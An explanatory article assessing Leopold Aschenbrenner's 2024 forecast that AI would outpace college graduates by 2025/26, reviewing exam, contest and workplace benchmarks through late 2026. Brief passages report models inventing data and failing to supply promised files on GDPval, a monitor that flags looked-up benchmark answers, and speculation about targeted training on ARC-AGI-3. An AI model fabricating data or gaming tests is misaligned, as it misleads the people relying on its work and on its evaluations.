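# Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast that AI would outpace many college graduates by 2025/26

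## What the forecast said and how to judge it

Leopold Aschenbrenner is a former OpenAI researcher and the founder of an AI hedge fund. According to Fortune (2025), most people first heard of him when he published a 165-page essay online in June 2024. In that essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that AI able to do the whole job of an AI researcher is plausible by 2027, that systems smarter than any human will follow before the decade ends, and that the US government will take charge of building them. He also forecasts in the introduction that AI will outpace many college graduates by 2025/26. He named no test for this forecast, and his wording of it varied.

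### The wordings

The forecast appears in three versions, one on the essay's website, one in a PDF that Aschenbrenner marked as updated on 6 June 2024, and one that he gave aloud in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who published it as *Leopold Aschenbrenner* to accompany the essay. A later chapter about the government takeover, "The Project", includes a companion forecast about PhDs with nearly the same date.

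| Where | Wording | Whom AI has to beat |
|---|---|---|
| Website introduction, Aschenbrenner | "will outpace many college graduates" | An unstated number of graduates |
| PDF introduction, Aschenbrenner | "will outpace college graduates" | Graduates in general |
| Interview, Patel | "basically smarter than most college graduates" | More than half of graduates |
| "The Project", Aschenbrenner | "outcompete PhDs in raw problem-solving smarts" | PhDs, at problem-solving |

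The web page is dated only by month, so the two written texts do not show whether he added or removed "many". Either way, the strong form reached the press. Heise's *Ex-OpenAI employee writes AI essay* reported to German readers that he expected AI to be smarter than most college graduates within a year or two.

By "outpace", Aschenbrenner probably meant "be smarter than" rather than "be faster than". The next sentence of the introduction says that by the end of the decade the machines will be "smarter than you or I", and in the interview he used "smarter" for the graduates too. The PhD forecast is harder to meet because it picks a stronger group of people, but easier because it covers only "raw problem-solving" and he softened the date to "2025/2026 or so". A model that met it would presumably also solve problems better than most people with a bachelor's degree, though it might not be able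 to do their work.

### The reasoning behind it

Aschenbrenner began by comparing OpenAI's models with schoolchildren. GPT-2 (2019) was the preschooler, which could string together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five. GPT-3 (2020) was the elementary schooler, which could correct grammar and write simple marketing copy. GPT-4 (2023) was the smart high-schooler, which wrote sophisticated code and outscored the vast majority of high-school students on tests such as the SAT, the American college-entrance exam. He then asked what had driven this progress and whether it would continue.

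Much of his answer is a count of orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten, in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. If a lab trains on ten times the hardware with a method that needs a tenth of the computation for the same result, effective compute grows a hundredfold, or two OOMs. He estimates that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, raw computing power grew by a factor of 3,000 to 10,000 (3.5 to 4 OOMs) and algorithms added another 1 to 2 OOMs, for a total of 4.5 to 6. He expected 3 to 6 more in the four years after GPT-4, with a best guess of about 5. Hardware and algorithms had each been adding about half an OOM a year, or one OOM together, and the period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is a little under five years.

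Growth of about that size had taken models from the level of a preschooler to that of a high-schooler. Aschenbrenner thought another round would likely produce a model that could outperform PhDs and the best experts in a field.

This calculation runs from 2023 to the end of 2027 and doesn't mention college graduates, but a reader can interpolate. At one OOM a year, effective compute would have grown by about 2.8 OOMs by the end of 2025 and 3.8 by the end of 2026, somewhere between half and three quarters of the way from the high-schooler to the expert. A college graduate would fall in that range, and the forecast about graduates probably rests only on this interpolation. The weak step is converting OOMs into levels of education. Aschenbrenner has good evidence that models improve steadily as effective compute grows, but he calls the extrapolation to particular abilities rough and qualitative,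 and his count doesn't establish how many OOMs correspond to a bachelor's degree.

Aschenbrenner also said that AI was advancing at roughly three times the pace of a child's development, and that the child had "just graduated high school". Taken literally, this gives the wrong date. If GPT-4 was 18 years old in March 2023, it would complete a four-year degree in sixteen months and graduate from college in about July 2024, a month after the essay came out. It would be about 26 by the end of 2025 and about 29 by the end of 2026. Aschenbrenner clearly did not expect college-graduate AI the following month, so the comparison is only an analogy, and the 2025/26 date does not follow from it.

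The writer Sarah Constantin argued that "mental age" misdescribes models and that "outperform" means little until somebody names the tasks. This seems right. Age is a useful summary of a child because a child's abilities develop together. A seventeen-year-old who passes a calculus exam can also remember last week, use a computer and stick with a project for a month. Aschenbrenner's own list of what models lacked in mid-2024 includes long-term memory, computer use and sustained work on one problem. He conceded much of Constantin's point, writing that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed" and that GPT-4 was far better than smart high-schoolers at some tasks but could not do others.

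He explained the gaps by saying that the raw intelligence was mostly there already, but fixable limits kept the models from using it. He called removing those limits *unhobbling*. It had already improved GPT-4's results on a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The tasks were for agents, meaning models that are given tools and a goal and take many steps by themselves. The base version of GPT-4 completed 5% of them. With the further training it had at release, it completed 20%, and by June 2024 better training, tools and supporting software had brought the same base model to nearly 40%.

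Aschenbrenner thought models still needed three improvements. First, they had to learn the context of a job. He compared GPT-4 to a clever new hire who arrived five minutes ago and has not read the company's documents or met the team, but would be useful in a month. Second, models had to think for longer. They produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, the few hundred tokens GPT-4 could use coherently equal a few minutes of thought, and a few million would equal months. Third, models had to use a computer as an office worker does, with email, shared documents and video calls. He called an agent that could do all of this a *drop-in remote worker*. It would join a company, learn the job and work independently for weeks to finish a project.

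He was unsure how quickly this would come. When Patel pressed him on how long it would take to teach models to think for longer, he answered "between six months and three years", which, counting from June 2024, is between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2027.

### What a judge has to decide

The forecast's deadline, "by 2025/26", could mean the end of 2025 or the end of 2026. Elsewhere in the essay, Aschenbrenner uses the same slash for a span of years in which something happens (a government project "by 27/28", for instance), which favours the later date. But the wording is loose, and someone who read it in 2024 could fairly have expected results in 2025. A result from 2026 therefore meets the deadline only on the more lenient reading.

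School and university exams are a natural test of the forecast, since Aschenbrenner's comparison of AI models to students rests on them, but they are too easy to use alone. By his own account, GPT-4 had already mostly solved the standard high-school and college aptitude tests, and in 2023 it got an A on the economist Bryan Caplan's midterm, a mark that would have been among the best in the class. If beating students at exams were enough, the forecast was nearly true before he made it. He also expected every 2024 benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) to be too easy for the models of 2027, and added that this was "not saying much". A fair test therefore needs harder problems than these, and probably some of the desk work that graduates do. It doesn't need physical work, because he allowed that robotics might take longer.

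Requiring AI to replace graduates at work by 2025/26 would be too strict a test of the forecast. In "The Project", right after the PhD forecast, Aschenbrenner predicts that drop-in remote workers will "start to widely automate" software engineering and other office jobs in 2027/28. He gives the same order of events in the interview. After saying that models would be smarter than most graduates by 2025-2026, he immediately added that much of their economic usefulness depended on unhobbling, and that the models were "smart but limited". He also allowed that unhobbling might disappoint and leave the world with expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers, in which case the graduate forecast could still come true.

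However, an aside in the chapter on superintelligence suggests a more demanding standard. Aschenbrenner says AI will supply "junior software engineer interns" "in the next couple years", that is, by about the middle of 2026. An intern does real work, but someone supervises and checks it. That is more than passing an exam and much less than being a drop-in worker, and it seems a reasonable upper limit on what the forecast requires.

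Any comparison between AI and people depends on the human baseline, the score a stated group gets on the same tasks. Aschenbrenner gives an example from MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. A computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. A model that scored 60% would beat the student but not the medallist. Taken literally, "college graduates" means everyone with a degree, most of whom have forgotten what they did not use. Graduates working in their own field are much harder to beat, and studies of professional work usually recruit people with years of experience, who are harder still. The baseline also depends on whether the people had the time, the tools and a reason to try.

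**The threshold.** Here a little notation helps. For a given task, let

F = (number of graduates who score below the model) ÷ (number of graduates compared).

The interview's "most" means that F is above one half, so the model beats the median graduate. The website's "many" has no fixed number. If F were 0.1, the model would be ahead of one graduate in ten, which is a great many people across a whole country, but few readers would say the forecast had come true. The PDF says only "college graduates", which reads most naturally as a claim about the typical graduate and so is close to "most". One half is therefore the sensible threshold. A model that passes it also satisfies "many", while one that falls short fails the interview's version and leaves the website's undecided.

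Published results seldom include F, but some include a win rate, the share of comparisons in which graders prefer the model's work to a person's. F is the chance that the model outscores a randomly chosen graduate, so a win rate estimates the average of F over the tasks, provided that the people are typical graduates and ties do not count as wins. A win rate against experienced professionals probably understates F for graduates at large. An average human score is less useful for estimating F, because a few very strong or very weak people can pull it away from the median.

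F also varies between tasks, which an average can hide. If F is 0.95 on six of ten tasks and 0.05 on the other four, the average is 0.59. The model then outpaces most graduates both on average and on a majority of the tasks, but nearly any graduate would still be the better hire for a job that needs all ten done properly. This example illustrates Constantin's complaint, and it is why exams, single pieces of work and long projects need to be judged separately.

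### How earlier graders read it

Several people have reviewed the essay's predictions, but few say much about this one. The fullest discussion by a human writer is *Retrospective Book Review*, published in the newsletter AGI Friday in autumn 2025. The writer quotes the website's wording and answers "absolutely" for homework and exams, but finds "plenty of ambiguity" beyond those because Aschenbrenner meant more than exams. The same review rates the PhD forecast as at least plausibly on track and doubts the forecast of drop-in workers by 2027/28. The writer also asks whether Aschenbrenner was right if the gains came from unhobbling while bigger base models disappointed. That is a real difficulty for his theory of progress, but the graduate forecast could be true either way because it names an outcome and no mechanism.

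In March 2026 Jamie Harris posted *How did Leopold do?* (2026) on the Effective Altruism Forum. Harris supplied the prompts and framing, and Anthropic's AI model Claude did the substantive analysis, with two rounds of criticism from Google's Gemini. The post's summary does not grade the forecast about college graduates. Its most closely related findings are that benchmark results had broadly met Aschenbrenner's expectations and that the drop-in coworker had not arrived. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) also omits the forecast from its list of graded predictions. The list does credit Aschenbrenner with foreseeing models that generate longer reasoning before they answer.

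*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026) gives the only explicit grade. It marks the claim "On track", citing benchmarks of office work and programming and agent products already in use. Its author discloses that AI probably generated more than 30% of the text and that Claude helped substantially with the research. The author also changed the claim to "Models outpace college graduates across knowledge work", dropping the word "many" and adding "across knowledge work", which appears in none of Aschenbrenner's versions.

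That addition makes the forecast harder to meet, and the scorecard's condition for failure makes it harder still. The grade becomes "Wrong" if, at the end of 2026, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at that time) cannot complete most typical entry-level office tasks from start to finish without a person fixing their work. The author calls this the "drop-in coworker" standard. Aschenbrenner forecast that models would meet that standard in 2027/28, so a model could fail the scorecard's test this December and still have done what he said it would by then.

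## Exams and academic problems

### Where models stood in mid-2024

In the month that Aschenbrenner published his essay, researchers at the University of Reading in England reported that GPT-4 had outscored most of their psychology students. In the summer of 2023, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues opened 33 fake student accounts and submitted 63 unedited GPT-4 scripts in five undergraduate modules, alongside 1,134 scripts from real students (*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, 2024). The markers, who did not know about the study, flagged four of the AI scripts. The rest earned marks about half a degree class higher than the students' on average, and only 16% of student scripts beat the median AI script on the same module. F, the share of people who score below the model, was therefore at most 0.84, and slightly lower if any students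 tied with it.

GPT-4 did worse than the students in the only final-year module, where it had three scripts against 42. Scarfe and colleagues repeatedly drew three students at random and compared their median mark with the AI's. The AI won 19% of the draws. A little algebra turns that figure into F. The AI wins a draw when at least two of the three students scored below its median. If k of the 42 students did, the chance of a win is

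[C(k,2) × (42 − k) + C(k,3)] ÷ C(42,3),

where C(n,r) is the number of ways to choose r students from n. For k = 12 this comes to 2,200 ÷ 11,480, or 19%. So about 12 of the 42 students scored below the AI's median, and F was about 0.29.

GPT-4 did not outpace the final-year students, who were the closest people in the study to graduates, though this result is based on only three scripts. The students took these exams at home with books and internet access. Some may have used AI themselves, in which case the study was partly comparing GPT-4 with AI-assisted work.

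Specialists were clearly ahead on harder questions. GPQA is a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, written so that outsiders cannot simply look up the answers. Aschenbrenner reported that Claude 3 Opus, then one of the best models, scored about 60%, and people with PhDs in the relevant field about 80%. The 60% was for the hardest subset, Diamond, and was based on the model's most common answer from 32 attempts. He expected models to master GPQA within "the next generation or two".

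### GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

Models passed the specialists on GPQA well before the earlier deadline. *GPQA Diamond*, There's AI For That's table of developers' own results, lists GPT-5.2 Pro at 93.2% on 11 December 2025. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 96.0% for that model in September 2026. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured 96.3% in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. It also gives lower human scores than Aschenbrenner, 65% for specialists and 34% for skilled people from other fields with web access. The models beat both sources' figures for specialists, so the difference matters little here.

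For the forecast about graduates, the relevant comparison is the outsiders' score of 34%, where guessing among four options would earn 25%, because most graduates are outsiders to most of these questions. Claude 3 Opus already scored far above 34% in 2024, and between 2024 and 2025 models overtook experts in their own subjects. GPQA is therefore better evidence about PhDs than about graduates.

The score also depends on what a tester does when a model refuses to answer. Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model from 2026, declines some science questions under the company's safety policies, and testers can pass those questions to an older Claude model. When the testing company Vals AI counted refusals as failures instead, the GPQA score fell from 93% to about 56%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The drop reflects Anthropic's policies and has little to do with the model's ability, though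 such refusals would still affect a customer with a chemistry question.

Humanity's Last Exam is harder, with 2,500 questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives examples such as translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone and counting the tendons that a particular hummingbird bone supports. When the exam launched in early 2025, the best model scored 8.3%, and its creators thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of the year. This was slightly too optimistic, as Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had 41.0% without tools in early December. It had reached 48.4% by 12 February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, which puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields.

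Claude Fable 5.1 with tools has the highest score in OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, at 65.0%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 57.2%. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* uses different conditions, with only the 2,158 questions without images and one answer allowed to each. It lists Claude Fable 5 at 55.5%.

Models still score well below the experts' 90%, but no single person gets 90% on this exam. Reaching that score takes a classicist for the question about the tombstone, an anatomist for the one about the hummingbird, and other specialists for the other subjects. A graduate working alone would struggle with most of the questions, so a model that scored 41% in December 2025 very probably beat nearly all graduates. The remaining gap counts somewhat against the forecast about PhDs, though many of these questions test obscure knowledge more than the "raw problem-solving"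 that Aschenbrenner had in mind.

### Contests, professional exams and who takes them

The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics exam for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2025 the median student scored 2 out of 120, the average was about 10 and the best of the 4,335 contestants scored 110. The start-up Axiom received the problems from an official proctor while the exam was under way. According to Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026), its system AxiomProver solved all 12 problems, eight of them within the students' time limit. It wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

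The average alone is enough to put a floor under F:

1. Eight problems at 10 points each are worth 80 points, assuming full marks for a proof that Lean accepts.
2. The 4,335 students earned about 43,350 points between them.
3. Each student with 80 points or more took at least 80 of that total, so there were at most 541 such students.
4. At least 3,794 of the 4,335 therefore scored lower, and F is at least 0.875.

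The true value must be very close to 1, because half the contestants scored 2 or less. If the four late solutions also count, AxiomProver scored 120 points, more than any contestant.

AxiomProver only proves theorems, however, and the forecast was about general-purpose AI. Another specialised system, Seed Prover 1.5, solved 11 of the 12 problems in nine hours, according to Myers (2025) on a forum for Lean users. Better evidence for 2025 comes from programming. A version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at that year's ICPC World Finals, the leading contest for university programming teams, where the top four normally receive gold medals.

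People who enter such contests are unlike typical graduates because they volunteer, many of them train, and most are studying the subject. A model that beats most Putnam contestants would beat an even larger share of graduates in general, nearly all of whom would score zero. Beating those graduates is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because a test that almost everyone fails can't distinguish a capable graduate from a weak one.

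The same selection affects exams that graduates take for professional reasons, such as the bar exam, medical licensing exams, the CFA exams for financial analysts and the GRE for admission to graduate school. A model's percentile on one of these is F among the people who sat it. Most of them have spent months preparing, so F for all graduates should be higher. A sitting full of people who failed last time would have the opposite effect. GPT-4 already had high marks on standardised tests when Aschenbrenner was writing, so such marks were not new by 2025.

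The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, avoids the selection problem by testing literacy and numeracy in randomly chosen adults, in a survey called PIAAC. The OECD's *PIAAC. Proficiency in key information processing skills among adults* reports an average literacy score of about 283 points for adults with tertiary education, with national averages ranging from 249 in Chile to 314 in Finland. That 65-point range is nearly as wide as the 76-point gap between tertiary-educated adults and those who did not finish upper secondary school, so "college graduates" would be a loose standard even if everyone agreed on a test.

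In 2021, the OECD asked experts which PIAAC questions computers could answer. OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* concludes from their answers that AI could outperform 90% of adults in literacy and between 57% and 88% in numeracy. If 40% of adults are graduates, the top 10% for literacy could make up at most a quarter of graduates, so F would be at least 0.75. The low end of the numeracy range sets no minimum for F, because the 43% of adults ahead of the AI could include every graduate. These estimates are weak evidence because they are opinions about 2021 technology, not scores from a model. The experts expected AI to solve both tests completely by 2026.

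### Open problems and the forecast about PhDs

An exam has an answer key, so it cannot show whether a model can solve a problem nobody has solved before. In 2026 models began to do so regularly. One example is work on how close together prime numbers keep occurring. For more than a decade, the best result was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered this to 240, and in September 2026 OpenAI published a proof, made with GPT-6 Astra's help, that lowered it to 186. In November, Anthropic's mathematician Levent Alpöge and its model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how evenly the primes are spread. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the proof is in Lean and that checking it took less than 48 hours.

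Very few people with PhDs in mathematics could have produced either proof. Alpöge might have, so it is hard to say how much the model contributed to the second result. But there are too many results for human help to account for all of them. Palazzolo reported in *How OpenAI Beat Math* that OpenAI released 722 papers with AI-created solutions to mathematical problems in October 2026.

AI's results were less impressive on First Proof, a test from earlier in the year made up of ten new research-level problems. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that the best entry, which could consult several companies' models when it got stuck, solved six or seven. Some of the wrong answers cost almost $1,000 each, and the proofs often failed to cite earlier work. Six or seven is still a very good score, since few mathematicians could solve that many across areas outside their own.

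Aschenbrenner's forecast about PhDs has therefore come true in mathematics. At the end of 2025, the evidence for it came mostly from exams such as GPQA, and it was still reasonable to doubt it. In physics, chemistry and biology, the evidence still comes largely from exams.

### Do high marks mean the same thing for a model?

*Retrospective Book Review* raises the possibility that exam results indicate wider ability only in people. An employer can assume a good deal else about a student who passes a hard law exam, because studying for it also taught the student other things. Developers tune models for exams, so a model might do very well on one and have little of the ability that the exam is supposed to indicate. This possibility is the main reason to doubt everything above, though the reviewer was undecided about it in autumn 2025.

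The simplest worry is that the models have already seen the questions. Aschenbrenner denied this in a footnote, arguing that leading labs need accurate measurements and work hard to keep test questions out of training. GPQA's questions have been public since 2023, so his assurance is only partly reassuring. According to hugobowne's notes on *Humanity's Last Exam*, Anthropic guards against leaked answers on that test by blocking websites known to discuss the questions, having a second model read the transcripts for signs of a looked-up answer, and marking confirmed cases wrong.

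New questions are a better safeguard against leaks, so leaks cannot explain much of the following results. AxiomProver received the Putnam problems during the exam, so they could not have leaked into its training. *Putnam-like dataset summary* (Bieganowski, Strzelecki and colleagues, 2025) reports results on 96 newly written Putnam-style problems. The top models of 2025 scored high on these and lower on the real 2024 Putnam. Leaks would have produced the opposite pattern, though the new problems may just have been easier. General-purpose models also did well on fresh exams in 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists 99.8% for Claude Mythos 5 on that year's USAMO, the American mathematics olympiad for high-school students.

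Even when a test's questions are new, a model may have been trained for that type of test. The best evidence on this comes from ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzles meant to need almost no prior knowledge. In the second version, ARC-AGI-2, the solver has to infer a rule from coloured grids. Its makers tried the puzzles on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that every puzzle was solvable. In December 2025, ARC Prize, the foundation behind the series, reported that the best commercial model it had verified scored 37.6%. This made the forecast hard to grade at the time, because models that answered more than 90% of PhD-level science questions correctly were failing most of these puzzles.

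By September 2026, ARC-AGI-2 was mostly solved, with OpenAI reporting a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, had appeared that spring. It consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the aim. R&D World reports that every frontier model scored below 1% at its launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions and 99.9% with software that preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

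Either score could be considered the fairer one. Under the standard conditions, Astra keeps only the notes it writes down. A person playing the game remembers earlier thoughts without writing them down, so the second condition seems closer to how people play. ARC Prize nevertheless thinks a truly general AI should manage under the standard conditions, which have the advantage of treating every company's model alike.

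Human performance on ARC-AGI-3 was weaker than the slogan "100% solvable by humans" suggests. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes tests on 458 members of the public in San Francisco. A game counted as solvable if at least two people finished it. The results for the 25 public games add up to 145 successes in 342 attempts, or 42%. Some players may have run out of time, since they had 90 minutes for about nine games.

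When its reasoning was preserved, Astra finished nearly everything, and on 96% of levels it used fewer moves than the median person who completed them. If the hidden games it played are about as hard as the public ones, it beat the 58% of people who failed and at least half of those who finished, so F is roughly 0.8. Graduates might do somewhat better than the general public, but probably not enough to bring F below 0.5.

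OpenAI may have trained Astra on games of this kind. The format is public, and a rise from under 1% to 99.9% within months would fit either targeted training or a general improvement. OpenAI says that its software changes were not specific to ARC-AGI-3, but this doesn't rule out targeted training. Still, the objection is now harder to defend, because anyone making it must separately explain the results on science questions, new mathematics and unfamiliar games, and the open problems had no answer key to train on.

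Only the objection's point about uneven skill still holds. AI's skill varies even within mathematics. Myers noted in December 2025 that AI was still weak at contest problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and that one system had needed 16.5 hours for a single olympiad problem. The differences in skill between exams and ordinary work could be much larger. ARC Prize warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

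By the end of 2025, models had passed the typical graduate on almost every kind of closed academic problem, and the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 were the best remaining exception. But all of these tests have a well-defined problem and a clear standard for a correct answer, while a graduate asked to write a report for a client often has neither.

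## Single pieces of professional work

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* introduced GDPval, a benchmark for this kind of work, on 25 September 2025. A model must produce a finished piece of work from a brief and the necessary files. Professionals then compare the result with a human colleague's version without being told which is which.

### How GDPval works

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. To identify mostly digital occupations, they had GPT-4o classify the tasks listed for each occupation in a US government database, weighted the tasks by importance, frequency and relevance, and kept occupations in which at least 60% of the work was digital. The resulting 44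 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year. They include lawyers, nurses and engineers, but also concierges and rental clerks, so some of the work is not graduate work.

People from these occupations wrote the tasks, basing them on their own jobs. OpenAI required at least four years' experience and a record of promotion, and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The people it chose had 14 years' experience on average. For each task, the writer supplied a request, usually some reference files, and a finished piece of work. Other professionals reviewed each task about five times, and the writers revised it between rounds. OpenAI released 220 of the 1,320 tasks. The median released task takes a professional about five hours.

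The graders were also professionals in the relevant occupation. They read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and explained their choice. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted all 220 released tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, making 1,980 comparisons per model. The graders may sometimes have guessed who produced a piece of work, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

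OpenAI left out physical work and any task that depends on proprietary software, personal data, unwritten know-how or talking to other people. It also gave the model all the context in the prompt, whereas an employee often has to find it. The graders thought 89% of the prompts were about as clear and detailed as real instructions. But GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, so that it had to work out where the data was and what format to use.

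### The results, and what a win rate means

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model when Aschenbrenner published his essay, produced the better piece of work in 12.5% of comparisons. GPT-5, released in August 2025, did so in 39.0%. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best result in that first round, at 47.6%, though this figure includes ties.

When OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, it reported that human experts judged the model's work at least as good as the professional's in 70.9% of comparisons. The model won outright in about half of all comparisons. In March 2026 OpenAI reported 83.0% for GPT-5.4, again including ties.

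The win rate depends heavily on how ties are counted. If a model wins 50 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30, its "wins or ties" figure is 70%. Its win rate is 60% if a tie counts as half a win, and 50% if only outright wins count. GPT-5.2's results were close to this example. So at the end of 2025 the best model was roughly level with the professionals on outright wins, the measure that matters for F, and clearly ahead of them if ties count as half.

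F was probably higher for college graduates, because the model's opponent was the person who had devised the task, had years of practice at it, and had revised the material after other experts commented. If the quality of professionals' work follows a bell curve, and recent graduates have the same spread but average half a standard deviation lower, a model that matched the median professional would beat 69% of the graduates, or 84% if the gap were a full standard deviation. Nobody has measured the real gap, but it would be strange if 14 years of experience made no difference. F would be higher still for graduates of every subject, since most of them could not do a nurse's or a lawyer's work at all.

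Two GDPval graders judging the same work also agreed only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. If we ignore ties and assume that each grader independently prefers the worse piece of work with probability e, two graders agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 71% then implies that e is about 0.18, so even a model that was better every time would win only about 82% of comparisons. Random errors like these pull win rates towards 50%, so a model that is ahead is probably further ahead than it looks.

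Graders may share a bias toward good presentation, and a shared bias would not cancel out in this way. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and only 14% on plain text, where there is little to format. Attractive slides may have inflated Claude's score, or the plain-text tasks may have been harder, since they tend to come from different occupations.

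AI-graded versions of GDPval deserve less weight. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between human graders, but it agreed less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models. That is a problem because the grader is itself based on GPT-5. Artificial Analysis runs another version, GDPval-AA, which uses an AI model to compare the work of different models and converts the results into a rating like those used in chess. This is useful for ranking models, but the comparison includes no human work, so a rising score isn't evidence for or against F.

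### Job applicants, lawyers and bankers

Anthropic has made one of the few comparisons between AI and job applicants. It gives a difficult take-home test to applicants for performance engineering, the job of making software run faster. When it announced Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it said the model had scored higher within the two-hour limit than any human candidate ever had, so F among the applicants was 1 on that test.

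The model made several attempts and a selection process chose among them, which no applicant could do in two hours. Without the time limit, and working in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, it matched the best candidate. Anthropic noted that the test does not cover collaboration, communication or the instincts that people develop over years. Still, applicants for this job at a leading AI company are much better programmers than most graduates, so this 2025 result is strong evidence for the forecast on short programming tasks with a clear score.

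In October 2025, Vals AI published a comparison of four AI products, including ChatGPT, with practising lawyers working without AI. On about 200 legal research questions, the lawyers scored 69% overall and the AI products scored between 74% and 78%. These results suggest that the products would outscore new law graduates by a wider margin, although answering research questions is only a small part of a legal job.

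Other professional benchmarks are more recent but harder to interpret. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting, which agents carry out in Google's office software. By September 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first with 75.5%. Mercor supplies expert-made tasks to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) also covers finance and law, along with fields such as chip design and materials science, and in early November the best model scored 12%.

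The gap between 75.5% and 12% has more to do with the choice of tasks than with the models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) deliberately looked for work at the limit of what AI can do. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, they criticise GDPval for choosing its fields by their share of the economy, because they expect AI's effects to be concentrated in a few valuable areas. Their approach is reasonable for tracking the best models but poorly suited to finding out whether those models outpace graduates. A typical graduate might well score close to zero on GDPx, so without a human baseline, a model's score doesn't settle anything about the forecast, whether it is high or low.

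### Epoch's test of its own work

The best evidence against the models comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tried to get AI to do some of its own work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an earlier attempt by its researcher Anson Ho, in which AI failed all of the tasks. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, drafting short research reports and planning experiments. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, each model had its own workspace and Google account and about as much context as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

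Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee's work. But according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), every piece of work would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it. The models did better on programming and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgement. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style and given many examples, Fable 5.1 drew a chart cluttered with far too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a simple one.

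In November, a few weeks before the forecast's later deadline, Epoch tested six newer models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. They were among the strongest available, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard for an employee either.

A model can match experts on GDPval and fail at Epoch partly because Epoch's tasks require a worker to find the relevant context and infer what colleagues want, which GPT-5 had trouble doing when OpenAI shortened its prompts. The two tests also have different pass marks. At Epoch a model has to produce something the organisation would accept, whereas on GDPval it only has to do better than another person, whose work may also have flaws.

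Epoch's standard is therefore stricter than the forecast's. Its employees are specialists at a research organisation, and a graduate in their first week there might also have most of their work sent back. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first try, so the score leaves out one of AI's successes. The results show that models could not replace Epoch's staff, even on single tasks in these areas, but not whether most graduates would have done better.

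### Mistakes

In the first GDPval results, Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they did not follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok frequently failed to provide files they had promised. All the models sometimes invented data or made calculation errors. GPT-5 lost mainly on formatting, and some of its formatting errors were easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which disappeared when Patwardhan and colleagues told it to look at its pages before submitting them. The added instructions, a small example of unhobbling, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

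A slightly dull report and a dangerous one both count equally as losses in a win rate. To tell such losses apart, Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate a sample of GPT-5's losing work. The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", which covers failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5 should have won.

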